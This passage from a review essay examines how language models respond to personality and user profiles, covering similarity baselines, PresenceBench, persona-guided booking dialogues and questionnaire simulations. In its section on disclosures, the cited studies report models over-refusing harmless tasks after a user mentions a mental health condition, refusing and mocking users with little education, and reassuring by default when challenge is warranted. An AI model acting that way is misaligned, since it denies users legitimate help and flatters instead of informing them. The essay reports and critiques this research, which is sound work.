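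Research on whether models' creative writing is too uniform suggests how high similarity scores can be even when answers express different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each open-ended prompt and treated similarities above .8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined that threshold. When 15 models wrote metaphors on 12 topics, repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity of .805. In the earlier study's data, answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about .11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of .70 to .72, and between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs exceeded .8.

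Schaeffer and colleagues used a different encoder and different prompts, so none of these numbers is the right floor for the Chameleon study. But the numbers do show that .82 is unremarkable for two answers to the same question, and that sampling alone can produce similarities of the size Harry and colleagues reported, from .768 for Llama to .846 for Qwen.

The missing baseline is the similarity between a model's repeated answers to an unchanged prompt, and accounting for it could even reverse the ranking of the models. If, for illustration, that similarity were .79 for Llama and .90 for Qwen, the profiles would have lowered similarity by .022 for Llama and .054 for Qwen. Qwen, which looked the most rigid, would then be more sensitive to the profiles than Llama. Smaller models may well vary more from one attempt to the next, and Llama was the smallest of the three.

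*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a test that accounts for this variation. The researcher samples several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed one, then measures how far the similarity scores among the original answers diverge from those between original and changed answers. The researcher then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the divergence. If the real grouping gives a larger divergence than nearly all the random ones, the change in the prompt probably had an effect.

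Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question, adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". With GPT-4, four medical roles gave divergences of .20 to .25, none of them statistically significant. The comedian's .32 and an academic reviewer's .28 were significant. Someone who saw only the .25 for a medical practitioner might have taken it for an effect. They conclude that smaller models lack this sensible pattern. But in their results, Llama-3.1-8B, which the Chameleon study also used, shows it at least as clearly as GPT-4. No medical role produced a significant change in its answers, while three of the four other roles did. This was a single question, so it is weak evidence about either model in general.

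### Equal distances from the no-profile answer

In the study's F test, the six profiles moved the answers about equally far from the no-profile answer, but the answers could still differ widely from each other. For example, if the no-profile answer is at the centre of a circle and the answers for the six profiles are spaced evenly around the edge, each of the six is one radius from the centre. A test that compares these distances therefore finds no difference. Yet neighbouring answers are one radius apart, answers two places apart are 1.73 radii apart, and opposite answers are two radii apart. The average over all pairs is 1.49 radii, so the answers are typically further from each other than from the no-profile answer.

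The same holds for cosine similarity. If two answers each have a similarity of $c$ with the no-profile answer, their similarity with each other can be anywhere from $2c^2 - 1$ to 1. With $c$ = .8, which is close to the study's average, the range is .28 to 1, so the two answers could be identical or have very little in common.

### Similarity between one profile and another

The published figures allow an estimate of the comparison that matters, between answers written under different profiles. There were seven conditions, the six profiles and the prompt without one, which make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. Six pairs match a profile with the no-profile condition, and the other 15 match one profile with another. Harry and colleagues do not state exactly which pairs their mean for each model covers. If it covers all 21, then

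$$21M = 6B + 15P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{21M - 6B}{15},$$

where $M$ is the published mean, $B$ is the average similarity between a profile and the no-profile answer, and $P$ is the average similarity between two profiles. $B$ is 1 minus the published deviation. For Llama the deviation is 21.9 percent, so $B$ is .781, and

$$P = \frac{21 \times .768 - 6 \times .781}{15} = \frac{16.128 - 4.686}{15} = .763.$$

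| Model | Published mean ($M$) | Profile and no profile ($B$) | Two profiles ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .768 | .781 | .763 |
| GPT-4o | .819 | .794 | .829 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | .846 | .806 | .862 |

If models responded to the presence of a profile but not to its contents, their answers for the six profiles would be much more similar to each other than to the no-profile answer, so $P$ would be well above $B$. For Llama, $P$ is slightly below $B$, so replacing one profile with another changed the answer at least as much as adding a profile did. For GPT-4o and Qwen, $P$ is higher than $B$, as the claim predicts, but only by .035 and .056. Measured as 1 minus similarity, the change from replacing a profile was 83 percent as large as the change from adding one for GPT-4o, and 71 percent as large for Qwen.

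The pattern holds even if the published means cover only the 15 pairs of profiles, rather than all 21 pairs. $P$ is then .768, .819 and .846, which is still below $B$ for Llama and above it for the others.

These gaps are small enough (Llama's is .018) that the choice of encoder could matter. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) estimated how AI rewriting would change the similarity of news coverage. In one scenario, similarity fell by .010 with the main encoder but rose by .014 and .017 with two others.

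The missing noise floor also limits this comparison. If the profiles had no effect, every pair of conditions would have the same average similarity, and $P$ would equal $B$. Llama's $P$ and $B$ are close to equal. This is hard to explain if the model detects profiles without telling them apart, but it fits both a model that fully distinguishes the profiles and one that ignores them. Llama's sample answers, one full of worry and another opening with laughter, favour the view that it distinguishes them.

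For GPT-4o the percentage depends heavily on the floor, the unknown similarity between repeated answers to the same prompt. If the floor were .95, adding a profile would lower similarity by .156 and switching from one profile to another would lower it by .121, or 78 percent as much. With a floor of .85 the figures would be .056 and .021, or 38 percent, which would give the claim of shallow detection some support. Determining which case is closer to the truth would require sampling the same prompt repeatedly.

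### Changes of manner and changes that matter

A low score can also come from the role that every profile prompt assigned. A model that plays a role will drop its balanced overview and write things like "In my experience". This changes the wording a great deal, and it would happen even if the card described an average person.

Length also affects similarity scores. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) compared short texts with near-copies that changed a single fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium, and with faithful rewrites in a different style that were on average about five times as long. A 2026 encoder gave the near-copies an average similarity of .99 and the rewrites .83, and the longest rewrites scored lowest. If a role makes a model chatty or curt, similarity may fall even if the advice stays the same.

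The reverse error matters more for user profiles. Imagine that a model gives an anxious speaker the same advice it gives everyone, but begins with "Most people feel like this the night before, and you have already done the hard part." The user may care more about that sentence than about the rest of the answer. Yet all-mpnet-base-v2 averages over tokens, so a short opening counts for little. As a rough calculation, suppose the new sentence makes up a tenth of the answer and its vectors point in a direction quite unrelated to the rest. The cosine between the two answers is then

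$$\frac{.9}{\sqrt{.9^2 + .1^2}} \approx .994.$$

On a scale where .82 counts as moderate sensitivity, an answer that changed in just the right way would look the same as an unchanged one.

### A better test

Response similarity would still have a place in a better test. The encoder is small and always gives the same text the same embedding, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that comparing every pair among 1,000 sentences takes about four and a half minutes with embeddings and four and a half hours with a model that reads each pair together. Similarity also avoids the biases of language models used as judges, which tend to favour long answers and their own writing. With a measured noise floor, it is a good first check on whether a profile changed anything, though a negative result means only that the encoder detected no change.

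Most of the improvement would come from better comparisons, with several answers sampled under every prompt:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, sampled repeatedly | Chance variation |
| No profile and a neutral text of equal length | The effect of extra text or of a general instruction |
| Neutral text and a profile | The effect of describing a particular kind of person |
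| The right profile and a deliberately wrong one | The effect of describing this person correctly |

The neutral text should keep everything except the psychology. A neutral role profile could keep the line "You are a person with the following characteristics" and then list the person's commute and favourite breakfast. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues included a wrong profile but no neutral one, which they acknowledge as a gap in their design. They propose a version of their profile that keeps the wording and the instruction to adapt but omits the numbers. This control is useful even with random sampling switched off, because an irrelevant change to a prompt can also alter the answer.

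Repeated sampling is practical. The Chameleon design produced 2,667 answers, so ten samples of each would make 26,670, most of them probably short. The analysis should also compare conditions within each question.

Content and tone need separate scores. For opinion questions, a judge can place each answer on a scale from one position to its opposite. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) uses such scales, from 0 to 10, with instructions to score only the position the answer asserts. On its control question, about pineapple on pizza, an answer that calls it a matter of taste and leans neither way gets a 5. A scale like this would separate two people who disagree about lending money, even if their wording was very similar. For practical advice, judges could list the recommendations in two answers and count how many appear in both.

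A style encoder could supply a first score for tone. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) measured the same texts with an ordinary encoder and with StyleDistance, which shows that using both is practical. But style encoders learn features such as formality and an author's habits, and how well they detect reassurance is uncertain. People should therefore also rate qualities such as warmth and directness.

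The most direct test of sensitivity is to show a judge one answer and six profiles, and ask which profile the model received. A judge who guessed at random on 127 answers would get about 21 right and would rarely get more than 30. A language model can judge most of the answers, because its accuracy is easy to check. Human judges are needed too, since a language model might pick up on punctuation patterns that no reader would notice. The researchers would also have to remove answers that simply repeat the profile.

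With role profiles, a high rate of correct guesses is close to the goal, because a well-played anxious person should be recognisable. With user profiles, it shows that the answers change with the profile, but not that they are adapted to the user's needs. To test for adaptation, raters have to know which user asked the question and judge whether the answer written for that user serves them better than the answers written under the neutral text and the wrong profile.

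## How models answer when the profile describes the user

The Chameleon study gave its models roles to play, so it cannot show what an assistant does when it learns that the user is anxious or exhausted. Other studies have put the description where a personalised assistant would find it, in a user profile or in the user's own message. In most of these studies the description changed the answers, but often not in a way that helped the user.

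### The right state and the wrong state

In PresenceBench, Arroyo Gallego and colleagues measured two effects. Receptivity is how much an answer improves when the prompt describes the user's state. Specificity is how much better the answer is when that description is correct than when it is wrong.

The researchers invented nine states and assigned them to the test scenarios. A depleted user had readiness, flow and stability of about 18, 22 and 18 percent, and a user at their peak had about 86, 88 and 84. In the basic instruction to adapt, the researchers did not explain how a low percentage should affect tone or length.

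Each model answered under five conditions. One prompt contained no state, one contained the right state and one contained a wrong state. The other two added guidance on how to respond, which the researchers derived from the right state in one and the wrong state in the other. The scenarios were 18 single questions, six scripted three-turn exchanges and six conversations with a simulated user.

Two raters from outside the company compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model or condition had produced them. They knew the user's real state and judged both answers against it, so an answer that suited only the wrong state got no credit for that. The preferred answer scored 1, a tie scored .5, and an answer that got the task wrong could not win. An average of .5 means no preference. The table gives the averages with their 95 percent intervals.

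| Model | Right state against none | Right state and guidance against none | Right state against wrong state | Right state and guidance against wrong state and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | .717 (.617–.833) | .683 (.517–.833) | .500 (.333–.650) | .500 (.333–.667) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | .550 (.383–.717) | .767 (.617–.900) | .667 (.500–.817) | .467 (.300–.633) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | .567 (.417–.717) | .633 (.467–.800) | .617 (.467–.767) | .550 (.400–.700) |
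| GPT-5.6 Terra | .603 (.448–.741) | .650 (.500–.783) | .517 (.367–.650) | .533 (.400–.667) |

All eight receptivity estimates are above .5, but the intervals exclude .5 only for Claude's two estimates and DeepSeek's estimate with guidance. All eight specificity intervals include .5.

The specificity test was too small to show whether the models used the percentages or merely followed the instruction to adapt. With about 30 pairs per comparison, an estimate had to reach roughly .66 for its interval to lie entirely above .5. If raters truly favoured the right state by 65 to 35, a substantial benefit, a test of this size would miss it about half the time.

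Combining the four models gives 120 pairs per comparison. Without guidance, answers based on the right state scored .575 against answers based on the wrong one, with an interval from .496 to .658, so there may be a small real effect. With guidance, they scored .513 (.421 to .604), even though guidance produced the larger gain over having no state. Within the precision of this test, guidance written for the wrong state served users about as well as guidance written for the right one. Some of the guidance may have been good advice for any answer.

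The raters also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how well its structure, pacing and demands on the reader suited the user's state. Correctness was already close to 5 without a state and did not improve. Suitability rose from 3.70–3.96 with no state to 4.43–4.55 with the right state and guidance.

These preferences are noisy. A second rater judged a fifth of the pairs, and agreement on the winner was .551 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, compared with .959 for correctness. An audit also found that the simulated user had sometimes broken its instructions, for example by inventing facts. Without those conversations, two rather than three of the eight receptivity intervals exclude .5. All the researchers work for or hold shares in Area 2 AI, whose state format and guidance they were testing. However, they did not find a clear advantage for the right state,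 which is the result that would have helped the company most.

Human reviewers also checked 360 cases for safety failures and found 13, eight of them from DeepSeek. Six failures occurred in the 72 cases with the right state and guidance, and one in the 72 cases with no state. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .116), but a real effect is plausible. In one scenario, a user who has had headaches for days suddenly feels weak on one side and has trouble speaking, which are signs of a stroke. A model that has just read that the user has little capacity might soften its advice, when it should begin by telling them to call emergency services.

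### Traits that show in the conversation

A real user's state often shows in what they write, so an assistant may not need it stated in percentages. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested this by simulating 9,000 conversations about booking a hotel or restaurant. One language-model agent played a customer and another played the booking assistant. Each customer expressed the high or low end of one Big Five dimension without naming it.

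The assistant's prompt came in three versions:

- Neutral gave no information about personality.
- Try told the assistant to adapt to whatever personality the customer revealed, without saying which trait the customer had.
- Oracle named the customer's trait and described it.

Two other language models acted as judges and scored, from 1 to 5, how well the assistant's tone, pacing, reassurance and recommendations suited the customer's trait. They were given the trait but not the version of the prompt.

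| Customer's trait | Neutral | Try | Oracle | Gain from Neutral to Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 2.02 | 3.46 | 4.74 | 2.72 |
| Open | 1.84 | 2.77 | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Disagreeable | 1.29 | 1.81 | 3.17 | 1.88 |
| Neurotic | 2.65 | 3.82 | 4.17 | 1.52 |
| Agreeable | 2.51 | 2.88 | 3.81 | 1.30 |
| Unconscientious | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.65 | 0.77 |
| Conscientious | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.69 | 0.76 |
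| Introverted | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.53 | 0.35 |
| Closed to experience | 2.20 | 2.09 | 2.31 | 0.11 |
| Emotionally stable | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 0.05 |
| Average | 2.22 | 2.70 | 3.40 | 1.18 |

The assistants responded strongly to customers who were lively, curious, hostile or worried, but hardly at all to those who were introverted, closed or stable. For the latter group, even naming the trait raised the score by at most 0.35 points. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues conclude that current systems adapt mainly by mirroring overt emotion and energy.

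Part of this may be due to the simulation. Introverted and closed customers wrote only about seven words per turn, and the judges rarely recognised either trait from their behaviour. But Oracle told the assistant which trait the customer had, so the small gains there cannot be explained by the assistant failing to notice it. An emotionally stable customer may need no special treatment. An introverted one would probably like shorter replies and fewer questions, and a judge might overlook such changes because they are omissions. The two judges also used the scale very differently. Their raw scores correlated at only .15, but they agreed much better on which traits gained most from Oracle, with a correlation of .92.

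The results for hostile customers show that a higher adaptation score does not always mean better service. The judges also compared pairs of conversations and chose the one that the customer would probably find more satisfying. For disagreeable customers, Oracle more than doubled the adaptation score, yet the judges preferred Neutral by 68 percent to 32. Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.0 Flash had responded to the label by becoming hostile themselves, although these customers needed patience and a booking. GPT-4o mostly avoided this.

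Across all traits, the judges preferred Oracle to Neutral by 57 percent to 39, Try to Neutral by 60 to 35, and Try to Oracle by 52 to 43. An assistant that observes a customer's behavior can respond to the irritation or hesitation the customer shows, whereas one given a label is more likely to act on a stereotype.

The assistants were less accurate when they adapted. A truthfulness score, which was lower when the assistant made claims that the booking database did not support, dropped from 4.71 under Neutral to 4.61 under Try and 4.54 under Oracle. The largest drops, about 0.6 points each under Oracle, were for extraverted and open customers, to whom the assistants also adapted most. Perhaps models are more likely to invent details when they describe a restaurant in a livelier way.

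No real customers took part in these conversations, and the three assistant models are older. In a check on 175 pairs, people agreed with the judges' choice 59 percent of the time and with each other only 47 percent of the time. The judges were therefore about as good as a human observer at guessing what a customer would like.

### Traits and preferences

A profile might help a model decide what to recommend as well as how to phrase it. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Big Five traits help a model predict what someone would choose. The researchers generated 1,200 stated preferences, each paired with a multiple-choice question, in areas such as travel, films and finance. The model saw a person's preferences from other areas and had to choose which of four options that person would like. For example, someone who avoids small talk and finds parties draining would probably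 rather spend Saturday with a few close friends than at a rooftop mixer.

These are the results for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, where guessing would score 25 percent:

| What the prompt contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75% |
| Five preferences reflecting different traits | 29.25% |
| Five preferences reflecting the relevant trait | 63.00% |
| The same five, with a reminder to consider personality | 67.00% |
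| The same five, each labelled with its trait | 76.00% |
| Trait labels without the preferences | 37.75% |

A trait label helped when it came with examples of what the person liked, but was of little use alone. This suggests that a model can infer less from "high in openness" than from a few things an open person has said. With the relevant preferences, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.25 percent correctly, so strong models can make the inference once somebody has selected the evidence. Selecting the evidence is harder. Gemma's accuracy was 30.25 percent when a standard search tool picked the preferences by similarity of meaning, and rose to 43 percent when Zhao and colleagues trained the tool to match preferences by trait.

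This test is partly circular because the researchers generated the preferences and the correct answers around the same traits, so preferences that shared a trait were bound to be informative. A test on an existing collection of preferences, which the researchers labelled with traits only afterwards, is more convincing. Accuracy there was 46.25 percent with no preferences, 67.5 percent with preferences reflecting different traits and 82.5 percent with preferences reflecting the relevant trait. Matching the trait helped, but preferences reflecting different traits gave more than half of the improvement.

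When given only trait labels, the model scored low overall, but its accuracy varied widely between groups. It was right every time for people high in openness and 97.5 percent of the time for people high in extraversion. It was never right for people low in extraversion or agreeableness. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time, so the model was using the labels and consistently choosing the wrong answers for these people. It also had trouble inferring low trait levels from what people had said about themselves.

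Zhao and colleagues attribute this to RLHF, which they think makes a model treat a low score as something bad about the user. Their experiments do not test that explanation, because they include no comparison with base models. The results for neuroticism also fit it poorly. A low neuroticism score is desirable, yet with labels alone the model was right on only 20 percent of those questions.

In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), 90 participants judged messages that GPT-4o had written for them. Each participant recalled five moments from the past week, and the model wrote short messages encouraging them to be active at those moments. Some of the prompts included the participant's Big Five scores and others did not. Across 2,345 messages, adding the scores produced no detectable improvement on any measure, including how personal a message seemed.

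Participants who received a larger share of personality-based messages rated the messages as more personalised and appropriate overall. Hofer and colleagues suggest that personalisation works through repeated exposure. However, the researchers did not assign these shares at random. The shares varied because the model decided each time whether to send a message, based on the participant's circumstances. People in circumstances that prompted more personality-based messages may have liked all the messages better. The comparison between messages to the same person is more reliable, and it showed no effect.

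### Disclosures that make answers worse

If models simply ignored profiles, telling them something irrelevant about the user would do no harm. Several experiments show that it can.

In an early study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before factual multiple-choice questions, whose correct answers do not depend on who is asking. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography combined both traits, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. In some refusals it mocked the user's English, and in others it said the subject lay outside the user's experience. Claude answered the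 same questions correctly for other users, so it was withholding knowledge.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when models answered questions about emotion. One question describes Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and asks what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, whoever the user is. They tested 15 models with no profile, with profiles of wealthy and well-connected users, and with profiles of users who faced economic or social barriers.

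| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Adding a profile significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. The count of 11 somewhat overstates the problem because it includes a small model that lost only about half a point, but Claude and Llama lost 10 to 20 points. Most of the loss came from having any profile at all. Among the stronger models, accuracy usually fell a further two to five points when the profile described a disadvantaged user.

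Fang and colleagues also used DPO, a form of preference training, to teach two very small models to disregard irrelevant profiles. After 500 training examples, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users shrank in both models. Both answered more of the emotion questions correctly but followed instructions slightly less well.

A disclosure can also make a model less willing to help. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave models 176 harmful multi-step tasks that required tools, and harmless versions of the same tasks. Some prompts began with a bland biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

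On the harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent with no biography, 38.1 percent with a bland biography and 46.0 percent when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 19.3, 27.8 and 32.4 percent. More than half of each increase came from adding the bland biography, which did not mention health. Refusals of harmful tasks also rose in most models, which is a benefit, but users who disclosed a condition were less likely to get help with legitimate tasks.

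The disclosure had a modest additional effect that was not statistically reliable in every model. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have this effect, which suggests the models were responding to mental health in particular. Yildirim leaves open whether the models had learned a stigma or a rule to be careful with vulnerable people. The harmless tasks resemble harmful ones, so the models would probably refuse everyday requests less often.

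Changes in advice are harder to judge than refusals. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied how models' advice changes when users say they are autistic. They wrote dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes of autistic people and gave each dilemma two reasonable options. In one, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or rest. The researchers first checked that models changed their advice when users directly claimed the stereotypical trait, such as poor social skills. They then tested whether mentioning autism had the same effect.

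Across 345,000 responses from six models, stating that the user was autistic often changed the advice. Four stereotypes appeared in most of the models: that autistic people are introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. Models more often told autistic users to skip social events, avoid confrontations, stay with what they knew or turn down dates. Of the 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed, some found such advice supportive, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would keep people from having the social lives they wanted.

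When a user disclosed a diagnosis, the models often responded as if the user had said they disliked parties. The advice may well suit someone who finds company exhausting, but a diagnosis alone doesn't establish that. Describing the user's particular difficulties in the profile would make this mistake less likely.

### Reassurance by default

Disclosures can change the content of an answer a great deal, but in ordinary personal advice models tend to take the same overall approach. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from people and models to 1,280 situations that users had described on Reddit. The posts contain no separate profile, so the study tests whether a model responds to what users reveal about themselves when they describe their situation.

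Kumar and colleagues sorted replies into five types. A Healer comforts the person and helps them face the situation, while an Enabler only comforts them. A Stoic challenges the person constructively, a Doomer challenges them but leaves them with nothing to do, and a Technician gives practical guidance. The human replies varied with the situation, but the three leading models in the comparison reassured the person by default. The researchers call this narrowing persona collapse.

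The human replies were highly rated Reddit comments, and they are not a standard of good advice because Reddit users sometimes reward cruelty or wit over wisdom. When the researchers trained models to imitate those comments, the models' approaches became more varied, but replies meant to comfort often became enabling, and those meant to challenge often became cynical. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice rated the trained models' replies below those of the original model. Still, a model that reassures people by default will sometimes reassure somebody who needs to hear that they are wrong.

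Models may fail to detect what a situation calls for, or they may detect it and reassure the person anyway. To find out which, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The probe predicted, before the model began its reply, whether the situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help. It was right 65.4 percent of the time, averaged over the three approaches. The model's replies took the right approach only 30.8 percent of the time, slightly below chance. For situations that called for a constructive challenge, the probe was right in 75 percent of cases and the model's replies in 5 percent.

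This is better evidence for "shallow persona detection" than anything in the Chameleon study, because it measures what the model encodes separately from what it writes. But a similar classifier given only the input embeddings, before the model had processed the post, reached 59.9 percent, so much of the information lies in the words of the post. The probe's success also does not show that the model uses that information. And the correct approach in each case was determined by labels that language models had assigned to the human comments.

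The gap can be narrowed, though not easily. Adjusting the model's activations to make it less sycophantic raised its rate of warranted challenges only from 16 to 20 percent, so reducing flattery does not by itself make a model good at disagreeing. Training worked better. The best method taught the model to imitate model-written replies chosen to match the human approach, then used reinforcement learning to improve the quality of its replies. This raised the share of replies with the right approach to 44.9 percent.

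A second group of 159 people ranked replies from the retrained model and the original. They ranked the retrained model's replies higher 49.5 percent of the time for immediate appeal and 56.3 percent of the time for expected longer-term help. They also thought its replies were slightly more likely to do harm. Anyone who trains a model only on immediate appeal would therefore see no reason to prefer the more adaptable one.

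### Tone, structure and substance

An anxious user is a weak test of whether a model adapts its tone. In the booking conversations, even the Neutral assistant suited worried customers better than it suited most others, and it suited hostile ones worst. There is little evidence that a profile makes models drop their reassuring tone for someone who wants bluntness, brevity or an argument. Qwen3-Next and Gemini did drop it for disagreeable customers, but they overdid it.

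Models readily change the structure of their answers when a prompt tells them what to do. In PresenceBench's single questions, the models' output ranged from 17 percent shorter to 4 percent longer when the prompt gave only percentages. Adding guidance made it 33 to 54 percent shorter, though these figures may include hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer. Raters may have preferred the guided answers partly because they were shorter. That would also explain why guidance for the wrong state did about as well, and Arroyo Gallego and colleagues plan to test length limits alone. A developer who wants short answers for tired users would do better to ask the model for short answers than to tell it that the user's readiness is 18 percent.

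The main problem with the substance of answers is that it changes when it should not. A user's schooling should not affect the answer to a science question, nor should their income affect the model's answer about how Kevin feels about his promotion. Longer acquaintance carries another risk, since MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that real conversation history made four of five models more inclined to agree with the user.

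Yet some facts about a user should change the substance of a model's answer. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges rated the safety of models' health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, with and without information about the user. They rated health advice about 5 when they knew nothing about the user. The rating fell to about 4 when they knew that the user was moderately vulnerable, while advice to users with low vulnerability scored between 5 and 6. Advice that is fine for most people can be risky for someone with less money or poorer health, and a kinder tone would not make it safe.

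## How models answer when told to adopt a profile

A model told to act as an anxious person should describe itself as anxious on a questionnaire, write as an anxious person would, and make the choices such a person would make. In studies of all three, the effects are clearest on questionnaires and weakest in decisions, while the results for writing depend heavily on how a study measures them.

### Questionnaire answers

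*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest effects. Models described a week's meals, a Friday night with pizza and leftover cake, and a corporate lunch, then filled in a standard eating-disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. Without a profile, GPT 5.4 averaged 0.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 5.45, and the standard deviation between the four models was 2.30. The researchers then told the same models to be a healthy 25-year-old woman who eats regular meals and is comfortable with her body. Gemini scored 0 in all 50 runs, and the standard deviation between the models fell to 0.11.

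The models were much worse at distinguishing degrees of illness. Haase and colleagues also gave six models the published case histories of five patients, without the patients' questionnaire scores. One patient with bulimia scored 5.25, and the models' averages for her ranged from 4.91 to 5.68. Another patient, with purging disorder, scored 2.64, but the models put her between 4.08 and 5.37. Their answers about dietary restraint varied from case to case, while their answers about body shape were close to the maximum for all five. Cutting the case history down to a diagnosis, a few basic facts and the frequency of symptoms made almost no difference. The models responded much more to the fact that a patient had an eating disorder than to the details of the case.

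Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, varied the strength of a description more systematically. They used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long true-or-false questionnaire about personality and mental illness. For each of 15 scales, they added a strong, weak or opposite description to 100 everyday personas. For depression, the strong version describes suicidal thoughts and constant guilt, the weak version describes a mild case, and the opposite version describes a person who laughs a lot. A model that follows these descriptions should score highest with the strong version, followed by the weak version, no description, and the opposite version. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's scores were in the expected order in 91 percent of such comparisons.

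In most models, answers about depression, social discomfort and negative attitudes to treatment shifted the most, and answers about health concerns shifted the least. In the Llama model, the shift on depression was 3.6 times the shift on health concerns. The wording of the descriptions probably explains part of the difference. The strong description for health concerns describes the person as a hypochondriac, but the rest of it is about self-control, ambition and conformity. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and they could answer only true or false.

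Questionnaires may be easy for models because it is obvious what the items measure. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, asked models whether an item measured a particular value or trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged .69 to .83 on four standard questionnaires, but only .09 on realistic replies to users' questions. When the researchers made the questionnaire items less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say, the models' answers to different items about the same Big Five trait became less consistent. Song and colleagues did not combine the rewritten items with role profiles, but the same explanation could apply there, since a model playing an extravert has little to work out when the item contains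 the word "talkative".

### Unstable scores

A model's questionnaire scores can also change for reasons unrelated to its role. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models and shuffled the questions 250 times. They turned off random sampling, so the variation came from the question order. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Haase and colleagues repeated the same prompt 50 times and found much steadier answers, with 30 percent of items receiving the same score in every run.

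The models in the shuffling study still responded to roles. An antisocial role raised their scores on undesirable traits such as callousness and manipulation, and a teacher role lowered them. But a model could be both unstable across question orders and insensitive to its profile. For example, it might answer "I worry a lot" with a 2 under some question orders and a 4 under others, averaging 3, whether it is playing an anxious person or a calm one.

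Instability can also look like sensitivity. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42.$$

A gap of 0.4 between an anxious role and a calm one could easily be an accident of question order. Averaging each role over 250 orders reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.03, which makes the same gap too large to attribute to chance variation in question order.

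### Free text

When the task invites personality, even a small model can express a role strongly in its own words. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer questions about everyday situations as a person high or low in each Big Five trait. GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each answer expressed the trait. The researchers reversed the rating for the low role and added it to the rating for the high one. If both roles produced the same rating $s$, the total would be

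$$s + (6 - s) = 6,$$

so 6 means no effect and 10 is the maximum.

With a simple prompt, the model scored 9.72 for agreeableness and 9.50 for extraversion, but only 7.18 for neuroticism and 6.31 for openness. A more elaborate personality prompt raised neuroticism to 9.54 and openness to 9.21. The model could evidently play an anxious person, but needed more than the simple prompt to do so. This model is the immediate predecessor of the Llama model in the Chameleon study. The crowded cards in that study may also have been a poor prompt.

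In the eating-disorder simulation, the descriptions of meals also reflected the assigned profile. Three language models filled in the questionnaire on the writer's behalf, using only these descriptions. Their scores averaged 5.15, compared with 5.20 when the models playing the patients answered for themselves, so the exaggeration was already present in the text. Without a profile, text and questionnaire could diverge. GPT 5.4 scored 0 on the questionnaire in 47 of 50 runs, after writing that it had no body. But it also wrote sample accounts of guilt and comfort eating, which the same three models scored at 1.89.

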